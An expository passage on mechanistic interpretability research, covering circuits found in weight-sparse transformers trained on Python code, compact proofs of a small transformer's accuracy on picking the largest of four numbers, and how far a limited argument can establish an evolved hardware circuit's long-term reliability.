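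Networks trained with very few connections are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then searched for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

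The researchers spent roughly one researcher-day explaining each of three circuits in detail. They chose these three because they looked simple, so the other 17 circuits might take longer. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

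Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average makes the model write two brackets, as a list inside another list requires. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They had not used this failure to find the circuit. The model did make the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

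Even a complete account of a circuit covers only one task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine. The other 32 may serve other purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards explaining them by examining weights one at a time, without starting from a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

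Gao and colleagues say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. It also remains difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one, and trained translations between the two models' internal signals.

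### Proof length as a measure of understanding

An analyst who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of such a proof to measure how much an explanation achieves.

In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. A computer can find their exact accuracy by running all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs about accuracy use this attention pattern and copying to avoid most of that work.

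| Proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the main routes through the network separately | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces the calculations further, but by much less, and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and the proof must allow for all of them doing as much harm as possible at once.

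When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the numbers' positions, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. For most purposes, that result is enough to call this part unimportant. A proof is stricter than an ablation because it has to show that no combination of small errors can lower accuracy below the guaranteed level. Gross and colleagues regard the build-up of such errors as the main obstacle to short proofs for larger networks.

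### Answering one question

Many practical questions need much less than a full explanation. Thompson and Layzell never found the tone discriminator's timer, but they could still judge that the circuit was very unlikely to misbehave suddenly after long normal use. Predicting such late changes in circuits with loops is, in general, the kind of problem that Sharma and Srivastava proved PSPACE-complete. The tone discriminator is much easier to analyze because its input keeps resetting it, so an analyst has to consider only what it can do between resets.

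This argument needed the logic diagram and measurements confirming that activity stopped during each pulse, but not the smallest set of working cells.

The argument is strong evidence, but not proof. The resets fix the values of the gates, but a slow change in the unidentified physical effect behind the timer could survive them. The argument also covers only misbehaviour from the circuit's own dynamics. Thompson and Layzell treated ageing components and drifting temperature as a separate threat to long-term reliability, and an engineer would have to run other tests for those.
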